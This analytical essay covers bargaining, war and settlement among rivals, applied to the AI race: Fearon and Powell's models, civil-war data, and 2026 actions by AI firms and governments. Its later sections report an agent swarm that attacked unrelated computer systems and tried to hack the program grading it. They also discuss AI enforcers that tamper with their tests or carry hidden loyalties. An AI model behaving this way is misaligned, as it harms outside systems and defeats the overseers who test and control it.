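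That difference might mean some sacred values are easier to bargain over than others. But the weapons experiment had only 75 people with the sacred value, compared with 193 in the energy experiment, and the statistical evidence that the two groups reacted differently is weak.

Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a similar result among students at Indonesian Islamic schools, who became less willing to compromise over religious law when offered a material incentive. These studies all share authors, so they provide less support than independent replications would. Still, the effect appeared in several populations and on both sides of one conflict.

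Material benefits can nevertheless increase support for a deal in the population as a whole. The Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research and Tel Aviv University's *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2024) surveyed 1,270 Palestinians and 900 Israelis in July 2024, during the war in Gaza. 34% of Palestinians and 25% of Israeli Jews supported a detailed two-state peace package. When the pollsters added incentives one at a time, support rose to as much as 55% among Palestinians and about 60% among Israeli Jews. One paired incentive, half of which was letting Palestinian labourers work in Israel, raised Palestinian support to 54%.

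These figures combine absolutists with everyone else, so they don't contradict the earlier experiments. An incentive can win over most people who are willing to bargain and still enrage those who aren't. In a 2020 round of the poll, however, Tel Aviv University found that an average of one in five Palestinian opponents would change their minds, and that none of the paired incentives persuaded a majority of Palestinians.

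Recognition can also persuade people to accept a deal. Another survey round, the Tami Steinmetz Center's *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse*, tested measures such as having each side recognise the other's attachment to the land, releasing prisoners and changing textbooks. Measures of this kind changed the minds of between a third and just over half of those who had opposed a deal.

### How common are all-or-nothing values?

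These surveys don't give a good estimate of how common absolutists are among people in general. Between 46% and about 80% of the people in the Israeli and Palestinian samples were absolutists, but Ginges and colleagues chose those groups because they were central to the dispute. The share was between 11% and 14% among the Iranians, who volunteered online and were mostly educated men.

Most sacred values are also less demanding than the purist values that make a divided future worthless. A settler who would never give up the Land of Israel might be happy for others to have distant galaxies. In the 2024 poll, 89% of Palestinians and 87% of Israeli Jews considered their own people the rightful owners of all the land between the Jordan and the Mediterranean, yet some incentives brought a majority on each side to support dividing it. Values that really demand everything are therefore probably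 much rarer than sacred values, though surveys about particular disputes can't show how rare.

A small minority could still block a deal if it had enough power. In the larger Iranian study, people who considered the nuclear programme sacred tended to be closer to the regime. If the same pattern holds within factions, their leaders may be less willing to compromise than their members.

What people say about sacred values may also be a poor guide to how they value quantities. Dehghani and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people with sacred values were insensitive to quantity. This is a form of *scope insensitivity*, in which someone cares roughly as much about saving a thousand animals as a million. Such a person seems to have extremely concave values and to need only a small share of the future. But they may not have thought about the difference. If they did, they might care a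 thousand times as much about the million.

Reflection could therefore weaken the case for compromise by making values more linear. Forethought thinks advice from superintelligent AI might plausibly have this effect. Patience could have it too, since people who care about the distant future as much as the present tend to save more, and so may come to own more of the world. But reflection could also lead people to give up some sacred values. Government rhetoric helped make the Iranian nuclear programme sacred to some people within a few years, and people might also abandon values they adopted that quickly.

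But many people may not want to act on what they would conclude after long reflection. In Forethought's example, you might suspect that after years of careful thought you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger, and still buy your partner a birthday present. Forethought suspects that most people today would dismiss the idea of reflecting on what is best, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find their reflective selves unpleasantly alien. If so, people could still bargain based on the values they report now, long after better advice is available.

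## The record of wars and settlements

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some way of dividing it beforehand should leave both better off. Yet wars keep happening. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), calls this the central puzzle about war and works out what could prevent two rational sides from settling.

### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Suppose states A and B both claim a territory worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. If their values are linear, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A will accept any share larger than p − a. B will accept any deal that leaves it more than 1 − p − b, so A's share has to be smaller than p + b. Both therefore prefer a deal to war if A's share, x, is in this range:

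p − a < x < p + b

The range is a + b wide, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything. In Fearon's example, two sides have $100 to divide. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning all the money. War is worth $50 − $20, or $30, to each side, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If A instead had an 80% chance of winning, they could settle on any split that gave A between $60 and $100.

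The costs matter only in proportion to the prize. If the same two sides fought the same $20 war over $10,000, the range would run from $4,980 to $5,020. A war that is far too expensive to fight over a border province might therefore leave linear factions very little room for a deal over the whole future. (Aversion to risk widens the range, as in the race for 10,000 units.)

The earlier break-even calculations assumed that the contest destroys a fraction *d* of the value. If each faction's utility is linear in its share, the range of settlements that both prefer to fighting is exactly *d* wide. For example, if A has an 80% chance of winning and war would destroy 10% of the value, A should accept any share above 72% and B should agree to give A anything up to 82%.

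### Secrets and bluffing

Two sides can fail to reach a deal in this range if they disagree about who would win. If each side in the $100 example were sure of victory, each would demand at least $80. More generally, if the two sides' costs are fractions a and b of the prize, no deal can satisfy both when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1 + a + b.

Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. If "almost certain" meant 95%, no deal could have satisfied both sides unless their combined losses from fighting would equal at least 45% of the value of what they were fighting over.

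Fearon argues that a difference in information doesn't explain a war by itself, because the two sides could share what they know. But each side can gain by exaggerating or hiding its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War, Japan had much better intelligence than Russia and knew how far its own army had improved. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced this, and explaining how it planned to win would have made Japan less likely to win.

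Threats have the same problem. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Warnings are easy to make, so a state that intends to back down will issue the same warning as one that intends to fight. Mobilising an army is more convincing, but it also makes war more likely.

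If opponents disagreed about their relative strength mainly because they kept secrets from each other, leaders should become less confident of victory when an enemy refuses to back down, since the enemy may know something they don't. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis. Ordinary overconfidence, like that of the players in the wargame experiments, may be the more common problem.

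### Promises that a stronger side would break

Two sides can agree about the odds of winning and still fight because neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

Suppose that whichever state attacks first has a 70% chance of winning. A will prefer peace to attacking only if peace gives it at least 0.7 − a of what is in dispute, and B only if it gets at least 0.7 − b, where a and b are the harm war would do to each, measured on the same scale. Both conditions can be met only if a and b add up to at least 0.4. Repeated dealings don't solve the problem, because the victim of a surprise attack may never get a chance to retaliate. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself, since the European powers had the same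 weapons before July 1914 and had been at peace.

A change in the balance of power is a more common reason to fight. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and forced Austria to give way. Russia could have promised restraint, but it would have had little reason to keep that promise once it was stronger.

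Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large such a shift has to be. Suppose A's chance of winning is about to rise from p to p + Δ and then stay there, and war would destroy a fraction d of the prize. If B fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). If it waits, A will be able to insist on (p + Δ)(1 − d), which leaves B with 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). A can offer B everything until the shift happens, but that is worth little to a state that cares about the long run. A patient B should therefore fight now if:

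Δ(1 − d) > d

| Coming rise in the rival's chance of winning | Fight now if war would destroy less than |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 9% |
| 25 percentage points | 20% |
| 40 percentage points | 29% |
| 50 percentage points | 33% |

A concession can also shift the balance of power between the two sides. In 1939 Stalin demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had clearly wanted to avoid.

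A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. In the classical European balance of power, states that gained territory were supposed to let their rivals make compensating gains.

Powell thinks mistrust explains some wars much better than secrets do. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, British leaders became more certain about what he wanted, and they went to war because they concluded they couldn't satisfy him. Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* adds that the Allies made Germany no serious offers and from January 1943 demanded unconditional surrender, largely because they didn't think a deal with Hitler would hold. But long wars often end in negotiated settlements, which is hard to explain if the two sides could never trust each other.

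### Prizes that nobody can divide

Some prizes seem impossible to share, such as the throne of Spain. The immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was over which prince would take it. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes are often the real obstacle to a settlement, because one rival can usually compensate the other with money or concessions on other issues. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to divide construction contracts.

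Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility never explains a war by itself. If war would give A the whole prize with probability p, a lottery with the same odds would give each side the same chance of winning without the destruction. This holds even for sides that like to gamble, such as factions with convex values. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves nothing if the losing party can ignore the ruling and go to court.

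### What a race for AI would make worse

An AI race would probably worsen the problem of shifting power most. Suppose the United States and China are evenly matched, but China expects the American chance of winning to rise to 90% within a few years. By Powell's formula, China should attack now unless war would destroy at least 29% of the value at stake. A nuclear war might well destroy that much, but sabotaging data centres might not. Fearon's model of such wars assumes that the winner gets its way forever, which is unrealistic for most wars but a fair description of a contest for a decisive strategic advantage.

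Computing power could raise the same problem as the islands Stalin demanded from Finland. A state that gave up some of its chips in a deal would be weaker in every later negotiation, so it might refuse terms it would otherwise accept.

Secrecy would be a problem too. A laboratory that proved how far ahead it was might reveal how it got there, much as Japan would have weakened itself by explaining its war plans. If AI made surprise attacks more effective, it would also give each side more reason to strike first. Indivisibility seems less of a concern because galaxies are easy to divide, although some values lose most of their worth in a divided future. (AI might also help to enforce agreements, which would ease several of these problems at once.)

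Without such enforcement, each side might have to guard its share forever. Powell notes that states may choose war when continuing to deter an enemy would use more resources than trying to eliminate the threat. If two linear factions each had to spend 5% of all resources on guarding a deal, they would do no better on average than by fighting a war that destroyed 10%.

### How much wars destroy

*The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) identifies 694 cases since 1870 in which a war began on a country's territory. Economic data exist for roughly a third of them. The paper measures how far each country's output departed from its earlier trend, accounting for casualties relative to population. In a war of average intensity, output is nearly 10% below trend after about four years and still 5% below after eight. Full recovery takes about twelve years.

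In a study for the International Monetary Fund, Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026) compared countries that had conflicts on their soil after the Second World War with countries at peace. Output fell by about 3% at the start of a conflict and by about 7% within five years. An earlier policy brief by Federle and colleagues, also called *The Price of War*, put the average loss after five years at 30%.

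A faction with square-root values that is 90% sure of winning and 90% sure of being right should prefer fighting to an even split if d is below about 14%. The estimates of d fall on both sides of that threshold, so the faction should fight if d is 7% or 10% but take the split if d is 30%.

But these are losses of yearly output, and d is supposed to measure the loss of everything the future could contain. If output falls and recovers as Federle and colleagues describe, the total loss is about 60% of one year's production, which is less than a millionth of what would be produced over a million years. A linear faction that cared only about the long run would see almost no loss in an ordinary war. It should worry much more about permanent damage, such as human extinction or losing control of AI.

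Damage to institutions might also last. Federle and colleagues found persistent declines in press freedom, judicial independence and the fairness of elections in countries where wars took place. If the victors were about to make permanent decisions about the future, this damage could matter far more than lost output.

Measures of lost output also leave out much of the destruction. The Kiel Institute's *Economic Fallout* estimated that the Russian invasion would cost Ukraine about $120 billion in output by 2026 and more than $950 billion in buildings, equipment and other capital. Neither figure includes the dead, wounded, missing and captured, who in wars between states average 3.5% of the pre-war population of the country where the fighting takes place.

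The economic losses from war are also very uneven. Countries that fought only on other people's territory lost no output on average, while those that won a war on their own soil still lost output. A faction that expected to fight elsewhere would therefore have less reason to settle.

### How civil wars end

The two sides in a civil war usually want to govern the same country, so they are more like our factions than two states arguing over a border are. Toft, in *Ending Civil Wars* (2010), studied civil wars that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. Of the 113 that ended between 1940 and 2000, 70% ended in victory, 19% in a negotiated settlement, and 11% in a ceasefire or stalemate.

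The pattern changed in the 1990s, when 41% of wars ended in victory and 41% in a settlement. Toft says this was probably because the United States and the Soviet Union stopped arming opposite sides and the United States came under pressure to intervene. *Civil War Outcomes and a Durable Peace* (2015), a briefing from the German research institute IDOS, warns that policymakers too often assume wars can end only in victory or settlement.

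Toft found that wars were more likely to restart after a settlement than after a victory, and that peace was most durable when the rebels had won. The political scientist Robert Wagner had earlier suggested that victories last because the losers have little left to fight with. Toft argues that a lasting peace needs both rewards and punishments, and that negotiators have paid too little attention to punishing those who break an agreement.

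Ohmura tested this again with civil wars from 1944 to 1999. Peace lasted longest after a victory supported by peacekeepers or a power-sharing arrangement. This weakens the case for settlements, but it also suggests that a winner can benefit from sharing power with the side it defeated.

The terms of a settlement also matter. Toft cites a study by Matthew Hoddie and Caroline Hartzell of 16 peace agreements signed between 1980 and 1996. Agreements had the best prospects when the former enemies fully carried out a promise to share control of the armed forces. However, the sample is small, and enemies who already trust each other will find such a promise easier to keep.

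Barbara Walter, another political scientist, argues that the main barrier to settling a civil war is that the fighters must disarm with nobody to protect them afterwards, and that a guarantee from an outside power can overcome this. Small countries can ask a larger one for such a guarantee, but two superpowers competing for control of the future would have no stronger country to ask.

Balima and colleagues found that fighting resumed within five years after about 40% of the conflicts that ended since the Second World War, counting every kind of ending. It resumed more often in conflicts within states than in those between states, which they attribute to differences in how credible and enforceable the agreements were.

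A 40% risk of collapse doesn't necessarily rule out a deal, as long as neither side uses the truce to gain an advantage. Suppose two evenly matched factions with square-root values agree to an even split, and if the deal fails, they fight a war that destroys 10% of the value. The deal is worth 0.6 × 0.71 + 0.4 × 0.45, or about 0.60, compared with 0.45 for fighting straight away. With linear values, the deal is still slightly better, at 0.48 compared with 0.45.

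A peace can also last a long time without being a good outcome. A permanent and total victory would be the most durable ending, whoever won, so anyone who wants the future to go well by the correct values has to consider what the winner would do with that victory.

### Disputes with a court behind them

Most civil lawsuits settle before trial. Litigants resemble hostile states in some ways. Both sides save money by settling, and each may know things about its own case that the other doesn't. As Fearon notes, economists first attributed trials to the parties' conflicting expectations, and later traced those expectations to private information. Some cases go to trial even when the savings from settling are large and obvious, because the parties can't agree on how to divide them.

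But litigants have a court that can enforce their settlement. A company that pays someone to drop a lawsuit doesn't have to worry that the person will keep the money and sue again over the same injury. Two states have no such protection, so they may never sign a deal that both would like to keep.

The comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to enforcement, because lawsuits are often about money, which is easy to divide, and the loser usually survives. States also avoid war most of the time. According to Federle and colleagues, a given country has only about a 6% chance of a war on its territory in any one year.

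### The conflicts that reach the record

Datasets of wars include only conflicts in which bargaining had already failed, because rivals who find a deal they both prefer to fighting don't go to war. Tomasik suspected the same bias in what people notice about animal fights. To estimate how often rivals settle a serious dispute, researchers would also need to count the crises that ended without war.

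Comparing settlements with victories has a similar problem. Enemies may be more willing to negotiate when neither can win, and two sides that are both still strong may be more likely to fight again whatever they sign. Rebels who win may have had unusually wide support, which would help them keep the peace. Toft's results therefore don't show that the peace after a particular settlement would have lasted longer if one side had won instead.

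No war in these datasets gave the winner permanent control of everything, and people might fight for different reasons in a war that did. Fearon suggests that a small state such as Finland may fight a losing war to earn a reputation for being hard to subdue. That reputation would be worthless to a faction that had lost its last chance to fight. Fear of decline, however, would be a much stronger motive to attack early. German leaders in 1914 feared having to bargain with a stronger Russia, but a later generation might have regained the advantage. A faction losing a race for a decisive strategic advantage could expect to remain weaker forever.

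## What AI developers and governments have done

The companies and governments racing to build advanced AI are closer to a contest for permanent control than the sides in any past war were. Their conduct so far is limited evidence, but it comes from people with real stakes. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon advance faster than anyone could understand or control. The signatories described intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

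### Giving up speed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise that it would pause on its own under certain conditions, but it dropped those commitments in February 2026. A promise to stop alone is especially hard to keep in a race because it does not bind the rivals who would benefit from it.

Anthropic has since made smaller sacrifices. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (pretraining is the first main stage of building a model). The announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), describes six weeks as very substantial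 in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

By that measure, Anthropic gave up between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead, but the real loss is probably much smaller because its other research continued. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low.

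Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. It wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is about a third of a year, and Amodei had hoped for one or two years. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures don't independently confirm Lifland's. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

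So a leading company will give up a little speed without getting anything in return, and it may not have lost much by doing so. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors who thought the company had lost important ground would have sold. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and the shares had dipped the week before.

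Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This motive is close to the saviour premium in Tan's model. Amodei's alternative is a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices spread to the others. For example, Anthropic's recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then become more interested in it. Amodei concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into the race to build powerful AI as well as the race to the top, which is a bad trade if even the best current practices are inadequate.

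### Agreements without limits

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that President Donald Trump called "morally binding". It provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and leaves the companies to police themselves. Amodei called it only a start. On the same day, reports appeared that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding.

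The accord refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations, and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks took it to mean that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. All six signatories are American, so even strict terms could not have settled a contest with China.

In September, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments announced this in nearly identical words, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. But the dialogue involves no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according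 to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, shortly after the United States tightened its limits on advanced chip exports to China. They also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

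None of these announced terms limits how fast either country may develop AI or promises the loser anything. A leader that expected its advantage to grow would behave roughly this way, since waiting would improve its bargaining position. In September, Trump had cited preserving American leadership as a reason for not wanting new guardrails, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel could still become useful later. Each rival is more likely to halt if it can quickly confirm that the other has halted, and a working channel would be one way to pass on that news.

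### Promises to share

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known promise to give up a race. It commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The charter leaves the details to later agreements, but says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

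Several of OpenAI's rivals might now meet that condition, because the leading companies are close to one another and to automating AI research. But OpenAI is still competing with them. It could argue that none of them is ahead, or that none is careful enough to deserve help. OpenAI decides both questions itself, so it can keep the promise without ever acting on it.

A windfall clause is more precise. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of their profits if those profits reach a substantial fraction of the world's output. The expected cost of this promise is low while a windfall is unlikely, so companies should be most willing to make it before anyone knows who will win. But the clause shares only income and leaves control with the company, and a company with a decisive strategic advantage could simply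 stop paying.

OpenAI once made a similar promise. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond the caps going to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it replaced the caps with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company. The nonprofit does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is only moderately successful, because returns might never have reached the caps. But if OpenAI's profits became enormous, the caps would have sent most of them to the nonprofit, which can now expect about a quarter. OpenAI therefore weakened its promise in the case that matters most for control of the future. This is only one example, but it fits the worry that parties will revise such promises as large gains become more likely.

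Governments haven't gone even that far. Forethought recommends that the United States promise to share power and benefits, but this is still only a proposal. Forethought cites the satellite network Intelsat as a precedent for getting wary partners to join a project led by one country. Intelsat's founding agreements were explicitly temporary, which helped persuade other countries to join. Negotiations on permanent terms began after five years, and those terms came into force four years later.

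Some smaller countries may be able to insist on a share. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan each control parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, and new factories take years to build. Forethought expects this to give them substantial bargaining power early on. They have no chance of winning the race themselves, so they would have to use that power before the winner could make chips without them.

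### Would the winner control the prize?

A faction that wins the race gets to shape the future only if its AI does what the faction wants. Amodei's September essay cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. Some agents sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Anthropic has also had milder incidents.

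OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times report that Basu describes. Anthropic warned investors in a leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, so that warning is weaker evidence than the attacks.

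We can't estimate from these incidents how likely the winner is to lose control, but they make it hard to put the chance near zero. Even a modest risk matters to linear factions, which otherwise gain nothing from a deal except what the fighting would have destroyed. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning. A race gives the winner a 70% chance of keeping control of its AI, and a slower joint effort would raise this to 90%. Racing is worth 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, to the leader, so it should accept any share above 70% of the resources from a joint effort instead of insisting on 90%. Its rival would settle for about 8%, leaving a surplus of 22%. The deal has to include slowing down, because the risk would be unchanged if both sides promised to share but kept racing at full speed.

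Even an obedient AI might obey only a few people. Forethought warns that leaders could build systems that are loyal to them personally, or make that loyalty undetectable. If a country won the AI race, a small group within its government or one of its companies could then take the resulting power for itself.

### Checking that the other side is keeping its word

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. These are outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee, like the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some. Embedded evaluators could check whether a company is taking the precautions it promised, but a great power is unlikely to give a rival's inspectors free access to its most secret laboratory.

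States could instead track computing power or the movements of AI researchers. Forethought sees two difficulties. Better software alone might produce a huge jump in capability, which a count of chips would miss. Progress might also be so fast that a cheater could get far ahead before anyone noticed. But Forethought also says modern spying would make a sudden acceleration very hard to hide.

Inspections can work without being perfect, but how reliable they must be depends on what happens to a faction caught cheating. Suppose two factions have agreed to an even split, and a secret bid for control always succeeds unless the other side detects it in time. The table shows the chance of detection above which each faction does better by keeping the agreement.

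| What happens to a cheat who is caught | Square-root values | Linear values | Quadratic values |
|---|---|---|---|
| It loses everything | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| It returns to an even contest that destroys 20% of the value | 49% | 83% | Never |
| It returns to an even contest that destroys nothing | 59% | Never | Never |

Even mediocre inspectors could hold factions with concave values to a deal if the penalty for cheating were severe. But if cheating led only to a return to the race, no inspector could restrain a faction with linear values. When the split is uneven, the side with less needs closer monitoring. If a faction with square-root values had only 20% of the resources and would lose everything if caught, the chance of detection would have to be above 55% to deter it, compared with 11% for its partner.

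### Growing together, or threatening sabotage

Two sides can keep a penalty available by growing at the same pace, so that each stays strong enough to punish the other. Forethought lists three conditions for this: each side must be able to see the other's capabilities, no single breach can be decisive, and both must care enough about future cooperation to pass up an immediate gain. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites and on-site inspections to meet the first condition in their nuclear arms treaties.

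The second condition looks hardest to meet. Missiles can be counted, and a few extra rarely changed the balance. But a research team might discover a much better training method by accident. Its government would then have to either share the method or leave it unused and hope the other side believed it was unused.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on threats instead in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power is ready to sabotage any rival project that seems about to give its owner dominance. The standoff doesn't require a treaty or trust. Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and escalate to strikes on data centres.

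But a state would have to recognise when to act, and AI progress has no obvious threshold like the first test of a nuclear bomb. Acting too early might start a war over a project that was never going to win, while waiting too long might leave the state unable to act. Sabotage is also a weak deterrent if it only stops the attempt. A state that still has its agreed half after a failed bid loses nothing by trying again, so the threat has to include further punishment. And a standoff can only stop someone from taking everything, so the two sides would still have to agree on how to divide the future.

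### Putting AI systems in charge of the terms

A state could make its threats more believable by handing retaliation to an AI that would carry it out even if the state's leaders no longer wanted to. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, a Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, but expects that AI could answer a small breach with a small response. A state could also bind itself to a deal by installing an AI that would damage the state's assets if the state broke the deal.

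The difficulty is proving to the other side what the AI will do. Forethought admits that relying on an AI only shifts the problem of verification from a state's conduct to its AI's design. Inspectors would have to test whether the AI would keep to the terms. The swarm that tried to hack its grader suggests this would be hard, since an AI willing to tamper with its own tests might pass them and later break the terms. Even a loyal AI could do as much harm as a disloyal one if it mistook an accident for a breach and nobody could stop it.

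The two sides might jointly build an AI-controlled force to police the agreement. Human enforcers strong enough to do this would be an obvious target for anyone seeking total control. Forethought thinks an AI enforcer could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify, because both sides would design it. But each side's engineers would have to make sure the other side's hadn't given the AI a hidden loyalty, and no current test can rule that out.

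Timing makes this worse, because a deal is worth most early in the race, when the AI systems meant to enforce it would be new and untried. By the time people trusted those systems enough, one side might be too far ahead to want the deal. Forethought notes that leaders may also find the most promising mechanisms too strange to rely on.

### Building it together

If two rivals developed the most advanced AI in a single joint project, neither would have to guess what the other was doing. Forethought cites a proposal of this kind by Goldstein and Salib (2025). It also points to the European Union, whose early members gradually merged their trade policy and other functions, partly to make war between them less thinkable. If two powers depended on each other for essential work, each would lose a great deal by breaking away.

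Forethought calls a joint project with China extremely infeasible in the current political climate, but adds that the climate could change. A project limited to the United States and its allies would be easier to arrange, but it would leave the most dangerous rivalry in place, and China might see the project as a stronger opponent. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

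A joint project would also create a single organisation that might end up governing the world. To address this, Forethought proposes balancing power within it between countries or companies. The partners would then have to settle most of the questions that had divided them as rivals, including who could give the AI orders and who could overrule them.
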